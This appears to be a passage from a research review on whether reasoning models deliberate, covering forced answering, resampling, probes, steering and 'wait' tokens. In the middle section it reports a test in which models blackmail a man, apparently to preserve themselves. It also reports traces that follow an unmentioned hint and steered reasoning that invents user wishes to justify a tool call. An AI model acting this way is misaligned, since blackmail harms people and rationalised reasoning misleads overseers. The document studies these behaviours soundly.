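The grid study describes preferences that sharpen gradually. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, which forced an answer after every sentence on problems in mathematics, logic and science, describes a sudden change. It defines the boundary as the sentence $i$ that brings the largest single rise in the model's confidence $p_i$:

$$i^{*} = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

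This differs from the commitment point, which is the last change in the preferred option, however small. Every trace has a largest rise, but here it was usually several times larger than the second largest. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on a set of mathematics problems, confidence was mostly close to either its starting or its final level.

The boundary's position depended mainly on the model, whereas earlier work that the paper cites found that the question's difficulty mattered. Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of the reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The grid study also used gpt-oss-20b and found a median commitment point of 0.49, so the two papers give roughly similar estimates of when that model settles, but different accounts of how.

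Averaging explains part of the disagreement. The grid study's average curve would climb smoothly even if each decision jumped from 0.35 to 0.92 in a single step, as long as the jumps came at different moments. The six changes of preference per decision are harder to reconcile with a single jump, unless most of them were small and brief and came before it. Measuring the largest jump in each grid decision would show whether individual decisions shifted suddenly.

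The tasks also differ in when the options are available. The answer to a mathematics problem may not appear anywhere until the model has done the calculation, so its probability can jump at the last line of working. In the grid, all four moves are available from the start. An agent choosing between deleting a directory and keeping it also has both options from the start, so it might settle gradually too.

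The researchers also kept only traces in which reasoning helped. They dropped those where the model answered correctly without reasoning and those where its confidence in the correct answer rose by less than 0.5. That makes sense for studying how answers form, but it leaves out cases where the model started near its answer and drifted towards it.

The paper calls the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, the researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems. When they cut a trace at the boundary and changed 20% of the numbers before it, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole trace and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it stayed the same in 95%. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

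This comparison somewhat understates the later text's influence. When the researchers changed the later numbers, the model could still read the original working. When they changed the earlier numbers, they had removed any later text that might have corrected the errors. Corrupting half of the later numbers still changed 28% of the answers, so the later text has some influence. It rarely changes the answer, seemingly because it usually agrees with what came before.

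The same study has some of the better evidence that the model considers real alternatives earlier in its reasoning. In many traces, the model was confident of one or more other answers before it reached its final one. On one set of mathematics problems, these traces averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. The intermediate answers were also fairly consistent across traces of the same problem, with a median overlap of 0.71 between two traces (the number of answers found in both, divided by the number found in either). If these answers were just sampling noise, we would not expect separate runs to share so many of them.

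The researchers also made progress on the problem of hindsight by training a probe to recognise from recent activations whether the model's current answer was its final one. On gpt-oss-20b's traces for mathematics problems like those in training, the probe detected the point where the model settled on its final answer to within about two sentences in 92% of cases, and signalled too early in 6%.

### How often the preferred answer changes

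In many cases, the model's preferred answer stays the same throughout its reasoning. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning on four kinds of task, including writing a search query and choosing a tool, which agents often have to do. For the small model Qwen3-4B, the preferred answer changed on only 32% of questions. When it did change, the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

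Preferred answers often switched for a sentence or two and then switched back. Datta and colleagues therefore smoothed the record by accepting a new answer only after it had stayed on top for several sentences in a row. The 32% matches their smoothed figures. The results for Qwen3-4B varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Questions with any change | After smoothing | Tokens after the last change (smoothed) |
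|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 41.4% | 33.0% | 867 |
| Numeric answer | 80.6% | 76.5% | 1,193 |
| Search query | 46.5% | 37.0% | 107 |
| Choosing a tool | 2.3% | 1.2% | 856 |

On numeric problems, reasoning changed the answer most of the time. When choosing a tool, the model almost always picked the same one with no reasoning as it did at the end of its reasoning. The title, "decide early and explain later", therefore fits tool choice well but arithmetic badly. The last figure in the table seems to rest on only about a dozen traces, yet it counts as much as the others in the 760-token average.

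The 1,000 examples may have contained few close choices, and an agent has nothing to deliberate about if only one tool suits the request, so the result doesn't show that agents never deliberate about tools. Because the agents settled on a tool so early, researchers might also be able to read the choice from the activations before the reasoning starts, which probes could test.

Smoothing can remove a short-lived reconsideration along with noise, because either can appear as a brief reversal. For the multiple-choice and numeric tasks, Datta and colleagues recorded the most probable answer instead of drawing one at random, so these reversals were real changes in the ranking. But distinguishing a serious change from a switch between near-equal answers would require recording the size of each shift, as the grid study does.

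### Letting the model continue

Resampling, which is the restart test from the server example, avoids the interruption because the model continues from each point in its own words.

Forced answering and resampling can disagree about the same sentence, because the first measures what the model would say now and the second measures where it is heading. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) discusses a trace about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20, but the first digit, 6, is 110 in binary, which has only three bits, so the answer is 19. Suppose the model now writes that it will check by converting the number to decimal. If forced to answer at this point, it would probably still say 20, because it hasn't done the conversion. But if nearly every resampled continuation carries out the check and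 ends at 19, the outcome is almost settled.

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, used resampling to follow sixteen open models on four sets of mathematics and science questions. Every 16 tokens, they let the model finish the trace 16 times and recorded the share of runs that gave each answer. They define commitment as the earliest point from which one answer keeps a share of at least 0.8 to the end. Unlike with forced answering, a trace has no commitment point if no answer keeps that share.

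With 16 runs, an answer must appear in at least 13 to reach 0.8. An answer with a true probability of 0.9 would fall short by chance at about one checkpoint in 15. Over ten checkpoints, about half of such traces would show at least one false dip, so the method will often place commitment too late.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found that the point at which a model committed to an option varied more between individual traces than between models or tasks. Differences among traces by the same model on the same task made up about 64% of the total variance, so a single trace is weak evidence of when a model usually commits. Higher temperature delayed commitment on average, as we would expect, because it makes the continuations more random. Models trained to follow instructions committed earlier than versions of the same models without that training.

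In these data, the combinations of model and task with the highest accuracy committed earlier than average for the task, so early commitment was not a sign of carelessness. The combinations with the shortest traces committed later and got only 18.6% of their answers right. But the models were fairly small and mostly old, and their traces could not exceed 600 tokens, so this may not hold for current reasoning models.

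### Which sentences mattered

Resampling can also measure the effect of a single sentence. Bogdan and colleagues did it as follows:

1. They take a sentence $S$ from a trace and run the model 100 times from just after it.
2. They run the model another 100 times from just before it, so that it writes a new sentence $T$ in that place.
3. They keep only the runs in which $T$ differs in meaning from $S$. Otherwise the model would often write the same thing again, and the sentence would seem unimportant.
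4. They compare the answers in the two sets of runs.

If $P$ is the distribution of answers without the sentence and $Q$ the distribution with it, the importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)},$$

which is zero when the two are identical. Suppose the server agent deletes the directory in 60% of runs without the sentence "I should ask the owner first" and in 10% of runs with it. The importance of the sentence is then about 0.75.

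They applied this to 20 traces by a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that went back on an earlier step, mattered most, and calculations mattered less. When the researchers measured importance with forced answers instead, calculations ranked highest. Both results make sense if a plan largely determines which calculation follows, and the forced answer changes only when the model has done the calculation. Consistent with the resampling results, certain attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier text, concentrated on sentences that planned, expressed doubt or checked earlier work.

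This is encouraging evidence of deliberation, because sentences about what to do next influence what happens. But the researchers chose problems on which the model's success was uncertain. No sentence could have had much effect on a problem that the model always solves.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) extended the method from mathematics to a harmful action. They gave four reasoning models a test scenario in which the model learns of a man's affair and can blackmail him, apparently to protect itself. For each model, they took 20 traces that led to blackmail and resampled 100 times from every sentence.

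A deleted idea often reappears a few sentences later, which hides its importance. The researchers resampled until the idea no longer reappeared, counted the attempts this took, and compared outcomes using only runs where it never returned. Sentences about self-preservation, such as a claim that the model's survival comes before other ethical considerations, disappeared after about one to four attempts. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would shift a near 50–50 choice between two options by about two to four percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more and were harder to remove.

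Macar and colleagues suggest that the remarks about self-preservation are closer to rationalisations than causes. They are right that the remarks had little effect, but a motive can affect a plan without appearing in the text, so removing the remarks does not show that self-preservation played no part. A plan to blackmail someone would also be expected to predict blackmail, and the model may make the choice while writing the plan or may have already made it by then.

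Their study of job applications is closer to ordinary weighing, because the probability of an interview changed after a consideration appeared in the text. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to offer a candidate an interview, on prompts where its answer varied from run to run. One of the most common statements that strongly pushed the decision towards "no" was that the candidate's previous role was more senior than the vacancy.

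Resampling can also show effects that build up slowly. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, then picked 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They moved longer and longer stretches of each trace to a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The share of runs ending in the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. This differs from the sudden boundaries seen with forced answering in mathematics, perhaps because the hint slightly biased many small choices about what to recall and whether to reconsider.

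Finally, they inserted sentences at influential points in the blackmail traces, as in the one-sentence experiment in the grid. These sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested a pause. Those written by hand or borrowed from other traces had effects close to zero on average. When the researchers instead resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the target meaning, the effects were much larger, and for some targets the blackmail stopped entirely.

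Since a model's continuation depends only on the text so far, the difference must lie in the wording. The model's own sentences presumably fit the plan it was developing, and it often ignored or quickly overrode sentences that did not. In the grid, a handwritten sentence flipped most choices, but the researchers forced an answer immediately after it. The sentence also named a specific move, while the blackmail researchers' expressions of doubt were general. If the grid agent could have continued, it might have looked at the grid again and rejected the suggestion.

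## Whether expressions of doubt track a change of preference

In the blackmail experiments, expressions of doubt changed the outcome much more when the model had produced them itself. But reasoning models write "wait", "hmm" and "actually" so often that these words can't all mark a change of preference. A "wait" might appear because the model's preference for an option has just weakened, or out of habit, if training happened to reward traces with such words.

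### Reading the answer ahead of the text

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested whether a model's reasoning text keeps pace with the answer it is going to give. They used DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on two sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually take several steps to solve. After each paragraph of reasoning, the researchers predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

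1. A probe reads the model's activations up to that point.
2. Forced answering makes the model choose at once.
3. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text so far and names the answer it seems to be heading for, or abstains.

A linear probe, which looks at one token at a time, predicted R1's answers on MMLU only 32% of the time. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token and combines their activations, and it was right 88% of the time. The same kind of probe trained on random labels scored 28%, about chance, which suggests that the real probe was decoding R1's answer rather than computing an answer itself.

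On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, but Gemini could name the answer only later. On GPQA, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. To measure the mismatch, Boppana and colleagues compared how steeply each method's accuracy rose over the trace. The slopes differ a lot if the probe is accurate from the start and only Gemini improves, but the difference is close to zero if Gemini can identify the answer from the text at the rate the model reaches it.

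| Model and questions | Probe compared with Gemini | Forced answering compared with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Reasoning counts as performative if it continues as though the question were open after the model has settled on its answer. By this measure, R1's reasoning was performative on the easy questions but hardly at all on the hard ones. The contrast was weaker for gpt-oss-120b.

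One example was a question about what people meant by "New World Order". The probe gave one option a probability above 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, and the probability didn't change. Another example was a question about what a line of code would print in Python 3. R1 at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probability of that answer rose to 90%. At the 38th step, R1 wrote about a difference between the two versions, and the preferred answer changed in both the text and the probe.

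The gap on easy questions also has an innocent explanation. The researchers told Gemini to abstain unless the text leaned towards an answer, so it would abstain while a trace was still going through the options. Like the manager's memo, the later text might be a real check on the decision, but it seldom changed anything. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of R1's accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens.

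The probe was less accurate on GPQA (68% for R1 and 51% for gpt-oss-120b), as expected if the models worked out those answers gradually. The researchers had trained it on MMLU, so it might also have missed some early decisions on the hard questions. But training it further on about 20 GPQA questions hardly improved it, and forced answering, which needs no training, gave nearly the same result for R1.

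How performative a model is also seems to depend on what it already knows. The researchers tested smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that had been trained on R1's output. On MMLU, the probe predicted these models' answers less accurately at the start than it did R1's, and the gap between probe and text was smaller. A small model may have to work out answers that R1 can recall from memory.

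### Doubt in confident traces

Boppana and colleagues then asked Gemini to find what they call inflection points, which are steps where the model backtracks, has a sudden realisation or reconsiders something. They told it to flag only genuine changes of course. They counted a trace as steadily confident if the probe started at 90% or higher and never dropped below that. This was true of 215 of R1's 522 traces on MMLU and 124 of gpt-oss-120b's 514. The table gives the number of inflection points per step:

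| | R1, confident | R1, other | gpt-oss-120b, confident | gpt-oss-120b, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

According to the paper's abstract, inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe. The measured difference is much smaller. Inflection points were about twice as common in other traces as in steadily confident ones, where R1 still produced one every 50 steps. R1's overall rate was about one every 26 steps (0.038 per step). If these rates pool all the steps, the other traces contained about 85% of R1's inflection points, but also about 72% of its steps.

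The comparison also doesn't isolate traces with large shifts, because the "other" group includes traces where the probe's confidence stayed low throughout or rose smoothly. The result does show that models express more doubt on questions where they are less sure of the answer, but a learned habit of writing "wait" on questions that look difficult would also produce this pattern.

Timing is a better test, because a model that writes "wait" when its preference changes should do so close to the change. The researchers looked for 20% shifts in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next, and checked whether an inflection point was more likely in the ten steps after a shift. They also checked whether a shift was more likely after an inflection point. For R1 on MMLU, inflection points were twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one. This pattern did not appear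 on GPQA, and an inflection point did not make a later shift much more likely on either benchmark.

The results for gpt-oss-120b are inconsistent. According to the main text, its inflection points tended to come before shifts. In the appendix, a reconsideration followed 59% of shifts on MMLU, compared with 35% of stretches without a shift, but the pattern was reversed on GPQA. Changing the window size or the threshold for a shift also changed the results substantially. Boppana and colleagues report no consistent link in timing. One possible reason is that an expression of doubt can concern something other than the answer. If R1 writes "wait" and rechecks a multiplication that turns out to be right, the probe's reading need not change.

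*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines what models write just after proposing an answer. A word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" followed at least half of the proposals made in the middle of a trace, but only about 2% or less of final proposals. The contrast is partly circular, since a proposal is only final if the model doesn't go back on it. But the researchers also steered the models along a direction that represents confidence, which changed the probability of a backtracking word coming next. At least some of these words therefore depend on something like the model's confidence in its answer.

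They found a separate direction that distinguishes proposals in the middle of a trace from final ones. It was almost unrelated to the confidence direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028, where 1 means identical directions. Confidence in an answer may therefore be partly separate from readiness to stop in these models, which would help explain why a confident model sometimes keeps writing "wait".

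### Whether second thoughts change the answer

When models reflect on an answer they have already written, they rarely correct a mistake. *First Try Matters* (2025) followed eight models past the first answer in each trace and classified every later reflection by whether it changed that answer. The share of reflections that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. The models also reflected more on easier problems than on hard ones, partly because they reached a first answer sooner, so the reflection looks more like a habit than a response to need. However, the study couldn't count changes of preference that came before the first written answer.

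*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examined reflections that only confirm what the model has already written. The models tended to give the first words of these reflections a lower probability than the first words of other reflections. Random sampling could more easily have picked different words at those points, so some of this doubt may come more from sampling than from anything the model had found.

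Popular accounts of reasoning models often mention "aha" moments, in which a model suddenly sees a better approach. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models infrequently changed approach in the middle of a trace, and that traces containing such changes were generally less accurate. Events that met the paper's stricter definition of an "aha" moment were extremely rare. The pattern held at different stages of training and in more capable models from outside the study. Models do use backtracking words at a high rate after proposing an answer, but this is compatible with the finding if most of those words introduce a check rather than a new approach.

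The paper calls these shifts "harmful", but a model probably changes approach more often when its current one is failing, so the shift could be a result of the failure rather than its cause. Resampling from just before a shift would help distinguish these possibilities. Bogdan and colleagues used resampling and found that doubtful sentences had a large influence, though only on problems where the model's success was uncertain.

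### Adding and removing "Wait"

Researchers can also test what these words do by inserting them into a model's reasoning. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 reasoning examples and then made it think for longer. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) explains that when the model is about to end its reasoning, the software blocks the end marker and appends "Wait", and the model continues from there. This raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 50% to 57%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to about two more correct answers.

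Doubt can't have caused this "Wait", because the software put it there when the model was ready to stop. The experiment can therefore show whether the word has an effect, but not why a model writes it unprompted. The effect is also unreliable. In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), appending "Wait" sometimes raised accuracy, sometimes lowered it and sometimes made no difference. On most problems the models barely changed their answers and often repeated earlier ones, and on some they went back and forth between answers. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports the same test on a small model that had learned to reason within about 4,000 tokens. The model wrote more, but the extra text did not restore the benefit of longer reasoning.

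Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, did the opposite. They listed words that often mark reflection, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "alternatively", "maybe" and "check", and set the logits of those words so low that the model would almost never produce them. They call the method NoWait. It shortened traces by 13% to 31% on three mathematics competitions, with little overall effect on the accuracy of three models that had learned by reinforcement:

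| Accuracy before and after (%) | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 |

Most of these differences are probably noise. Five runs on 30 AIME problems give 150 answers, so a difference of two percentage points is three answers. Some of the gains might also come from the scoring, because the researchers marked any trace that reached 32,768 tokens as wrong, and shorter traces reach that limit less often.

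The models may still have needed to reconsider their work even when they could do without expressions of doubt. In one shortened trace, Qwen3-32B still rejected a false solution and checked the remaining numbers in the original equations. In its ordinary trace for the same problem, it derived essentially the same algebra five times. When the researchers prompted QwQ-32B to skip most of its reasoning, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 46.7%, so the reasoning as a whole mattered.

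The words mattered more for models that had learned by imitating other models' output. Without them, smaller Qwen3 models of this kind lost over 5 percentage points on AIME 2024 and over 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models depend on the form of the traces they learned from. If so, a "wait" can be a matter of style and still be necessary, because the model has learned to check its work only after writing the word.

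### The direction behind backtracking

Steering changes a model's activations before the model writes "wait". In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found directions in the activations of distilled R1 models that correspond to backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples. On 50 new tasks, adding one of these directions made the corresponding behaviour more common, and subtracting it made it less common.

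Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, asked where the backtracking direction comes from. They studied an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, along with Llama-3.1-8B, the base model from which it was made. Their method has four steps:

1. The reasoning model writes traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marks where it backtracks.
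2. The researchers record the activations 8 to 13 tokens before each of those points, usually near the start of the previous sentence.
3. They average these activations and subtract the average over all traces, which gives the direction $v = \bar a_{\text{before backtracking}} - \bar a_{\text{all}}$.
4. They add $v$ to the activations while the model writes, and count how many of its words are "wait" or "hmm".

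They computed one version of $v$ from the reasoning model and another by running the same traces through the base model. The two versions were similar (cosine similarity of about 0.74). Both made the reasoning model backtrack much more, but neither made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already represents whatever $v$ stands for, and training on reasoning seems to have taught the reasoning model to respond to it by backtracking.

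This is evidence that "wait" is more than a verbal tic. The direction comes from tokens before the word, and the logit lens showed that the base model's version does not directly raise the logit for "wait". Something earlier in the computation leads to the word, but Ward and colleagues could not identify it. When they used $v$ as a probe, it was active across much of the text and didn't clearly line up with backtracking, so they suspect it is one of several triggers.

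Adding random noise to the activations also made the model write "Wait" more often, though less often than adding $v$ did, and the text stayed coherent. Perhaps the noise caused small errors and the model reacted to them. Or the model may just tend to write "wait" when its computation goes slightly wrong. The experiment counted words and did not track which answer the model preferred, so it does not show that the extra backtracking, from either noise or steering, came with a change of preference.

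### Arguments inside a trace

Some traces read like a discussion in which one voice proposes an idea and another objects. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a large part of why reasoning models do well. They collected traces on 8,262 problems from R1, QwQ-32B and four models without reasoning training. Gemini 2.5 Pro counted how often each trace contained a question and its answer, a shift of perspective, a conflict between perspectives or a reconciliation of them. When the problem and trace length were held constant, R1's traces were 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than those of DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift of perspective.

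To count the perspectives, Gemini read the whole trace and estimated how many voices it contained. It filled in a short personality questionnaire for each voice, described that voice's expertise and assigned every token to one of the voices. Gemini found seven perspectives when R1 rewrote the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", and one in DeepSeek-V3's attempt. The seven included one that produced ideas and one that objected when a rewrite added something new.

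Kim and colleagues checked this method on 1,196 transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers correlated closely with the real numbers (0.86). Gemini assigned 82% of tokens to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. The test shows that Gemini can tell real speakers apart, but every debate had at least two, so it doesn't show whether Gemini would find only one in the notes of a single person who argues with herself. Gemini's counts of the four behaviours agreed reasonably well with a human rater's, from 0.63 for questions and answers to 0.86 for conflict, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more closely with GPT-5.2's counts, but two language models could easily share a tendency to read the same phrases as dialogue.

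The steering experiment, which doesn't depend on counting voices, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the 8-billion-parameter distilled R1, the researchers picked a feature that is active on words like "Oh!" when someone in a conversation expresses surprise. They then used it to steer the model on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and pushing it the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening it also produced more of all four conversational behaviours, more backtracking and nearly six more checks of a result per trace. Randomly chosen features helped much less.

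A feature connected with surprise can therefore make a model search better, at least on this kind of puzzle, but it is less clear that internal argument is the reason. Turning the feature down reduced the conversational behaviours but lowered accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, so the unsteered model didn't rely on it heavily. Trying many combinations also helps with this puzzle, and the two main accuracy figures aren't adjusted for the length of the traces. In the researchers' statistical model, strategies such as checking a result and setting subgoals accounted for less than a quarter of the gain.

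Kim and colleagues also trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the same puzzles. They rewarded only correct answers and the right format, yet questions and conflicts became more common as accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160 of 250, then declined as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them. In another test, small models trained first on dialogues improved faster than ones trained first on monologues with the same problems and answers. These results suggest that the dialogue style probably has some use. But Kim and colleagues did not track which answer the model preferred, so a "conflict of perspectives" in their data could be a conflict between options the model was still considering or an objection to one it had already ruled out.

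### Answer thrashing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, describes a kind of wavering with a much clearer cause. During training, the model sometimes alternated between two answers in increasingly agitated language, which Anthropic calls answer thrashing. In the published example, the model calculates the area of a triangle as 24 but writes 48. It notices the mistake, writes "I keep writing 48 by accident", and then does the same thing again. Eventually it suggests that a demon has possessed it. Its last line of working gives 24, but its final answer is 48.

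The correct answer is 24, but the answer key used in training was wrong, and the model had received a higher reward for 48. Training therefore seems to have taught it to answer 48 on this problem, while its algebra kept producing 24. Anthropic found evidence for this with an attribution graph, which traces the features that contributed to an output. The graph linked the 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. Anthropic also applied an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words, to a token in the problem statement, and it described a classic geometry problem with 48 as the standard answer. Thrashing often occurred on problems with wrong reward labels, though Anthropic analyzed only this one in detail.

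The back-and-forth in this trace reflected a real conflict, because two processes inside the model favoured different answers. But it wasn't deliberation, because the model reached the same result each time it evaluated the options, and that result didn't determine what it wrote. This is closer to *akrasia*, or acting against one's own judgement, except that the pull towards 48 came from a training error rather than from any reason to favour 48.

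Several emotion-related features were active during thrashing, including one for panic and anxiety and one for embarrassed admissions of a slip, such as a typing error. A frustration feature was active in some thrashing episodes and also when the model got stuck on a difficult integral. The panic feature was active in about 0.5% of training episodes, including many long traces that expressed no distress, so its activity is not a reliable sign of thrashing. Anthropic did not report changing any of these features to see whether the wavering stopped. It saw no such distress when people used the model in ordinary pilot tests.

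## Decisions readable before the reasoning begins

In the triangle problem, the feature behind the wrong answer was active while Claude was still reading the question. Datta and colleagues' results on tool choice suggest that models may make other choices just as early, and a probe could test this.

Esakkiraja and colleagues tried this with two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to call a tool. They used two benchmarks. Each example in the first, When2Call, has a request and a list of tools, which may be empty. The right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the tools can't help. The second, drawn from the BFCL collection, mixes requests that an available tool can handle with requests that none can.

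The researchers recorded activations just before the first token of reasoning, at several points along the trace and at its end. They trained separate linear probes at each position to predict whether the model would call a tool. Before the first token, the AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. It dipped about 5% of the way through the trace, then rose to almost 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the final probe's in over 80% of cases, and the final probe nearly always predicted the action correctly.

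The researchers suggest that the dip appears because thinking introduces uncertainty. A more mundane explanation may be that the model is usually restating the request a few words into a trace, so its activations at that token may have more to do with the rest of the sentence than with the action.

### Pushing the decision

To find out whether the models use this information, Esakkiraja and colleagues turned it into a steering direction. They averaged the activations before the reasoning over runs that ended in a tool call ($\mu_+$) and over runs that didn't ($\mu_-$), and took the difference. They then added a multiple of it to the activations $h$ at one layer:

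$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards a call and a negative one pushes it away. For each combination, the researchers pushed 100 examples towards a call that the model had not made, and 100 away from a call that it had. These are the shares that flipped at the strongest push:

| | When2Call, away from a call | When2Call, towards a call | BFCL, away from a call | BFCL, towards a call |
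|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 49% | 62% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 18% | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, reasoning on | 11% | 21% | 58% | 79% |

A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions in either model on either benchmark, so the flips don't come from general disruption.

It is less clear that they come from the state before the reasoning. The researchers computed the direction from that state but applied it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote, so it could have acted on the reasoning trace or on the tool call itself.

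The second row of the table supports the same conclusion, since steering worked less well in every column when the reasoning was turned off. If the decision were complete before the trace began, and the trace only explained it, turning the reasoning off should have made little difference. Perhaps steering tilts the text a little and the model then tilts it further, or perhaps steering more tokens has a larger total effect. In either case, something that happened during the trace contributed to the flips.

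Two other language models sorted the steered traces into categories. When Qwen3-4B flipped to a tool call on When2Call, they agreed on the category in 58 of 62 cases, and in 53 of those the trace had invented facts, default values or user wishes. In one example, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool was a volume control. Without steering, the model said it couldn't play the song. With steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. The model seems to be justifying a decision it had already made, but the steering acted on both the reasoning and the action, so it could have produced both directly.

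### More reasoning, same action

Steering against the initial tendency often made the traces longer, even when it failed to change the action. On When2Call, Qwen3-4B still called the tool in about half of the 100 cases where the researchers steered it against calling. Its traces in those cases grew from an average of 208 tokens to 477.

One of the resisted cases was a request for the weather in Quintana Roo, a Mexican state. Without steering, the model called the weather function immediately. With steering, it generated doubts about whether the function accepted states or only cities, raised the option of asking the user to pick a city such as Cancun, and then made the same call. The steered trace was 3.57 times as long. A vector added by an experimenter produced this extra text, which a reader would probably call hesitation because it goes through options and objections before returning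 to the first plan.

So apparent weighing can grow without affecting what the model does. In the resisted cases, traces lengthened in five of the eight conditions but stayed level or shrank slightly in the other three.

Qwen3-4B flipped less often with its reasoning off, which suggests that the extra reasoning was not what kept the model from flipping. This comparison is rough, because the two modes may differ in other ways.

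In all eight conditions, the examples that later flipped had longer traces before steering than those that held, for instance 537 tokens against 208, though in one condition the gap was only 7 tokens. We would expect this if the flipped examples were near the decision threshold. The length of an unsteered trace may therefore indicate how strongly the model leans toward its choice, even if the length of a steered trace doesn't.

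### What an early probe can read

The prompt alone may reveal what the model will do. If the list of tools is empty, or contains only a volume control, anyone who reads it can guess that the model won't make a call. A probe could then score well by detecting that no tool fits, without detecting the model's decision. The usual check is a classifier that sees only the text. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no such baseline, so we can't tell how much of their 0.90 to 0.95 comes from the wording. Another good check would test the probe only on the model's mistakes. If the model calls a tool when it shouldn't, a probe that detects the model's choice should predict the call, but one that detects the right answer should not.

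Every run from the same prompt begins with the same activations, apart from rounding differences, so no probe at the end of the prompt can tell which runs will end in which decision. If the server agent deletes the directory in 60% of runs and keeps it in 40%, a probe can at most estimate the 60% probability of deletion.

A high AUROC is compatible with this. Suppose a model calls a tool with probability $p$ on half of the prompts and $1-p$ on the other half, and a probe perfectly reads which half a prompt belongs to. For a random pair of runs, one with a call and one without, the probe ranks them correctly with probability $p^2$ and ties with probability $2p(1-p)$. Counting ties as half,

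$$\text{AUROC} = p^2 + p(1-p) = p.$$

We would get an AUROC of 0.95 if the model had 95–5 odds on every prompt and the outcome of each run were still unsettled. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, report that models can keep several options open while reasoning, and that their activations reflect the probabilities of these options. It is therefore safer to say that the early probe reads a "tendency" than a "decision".

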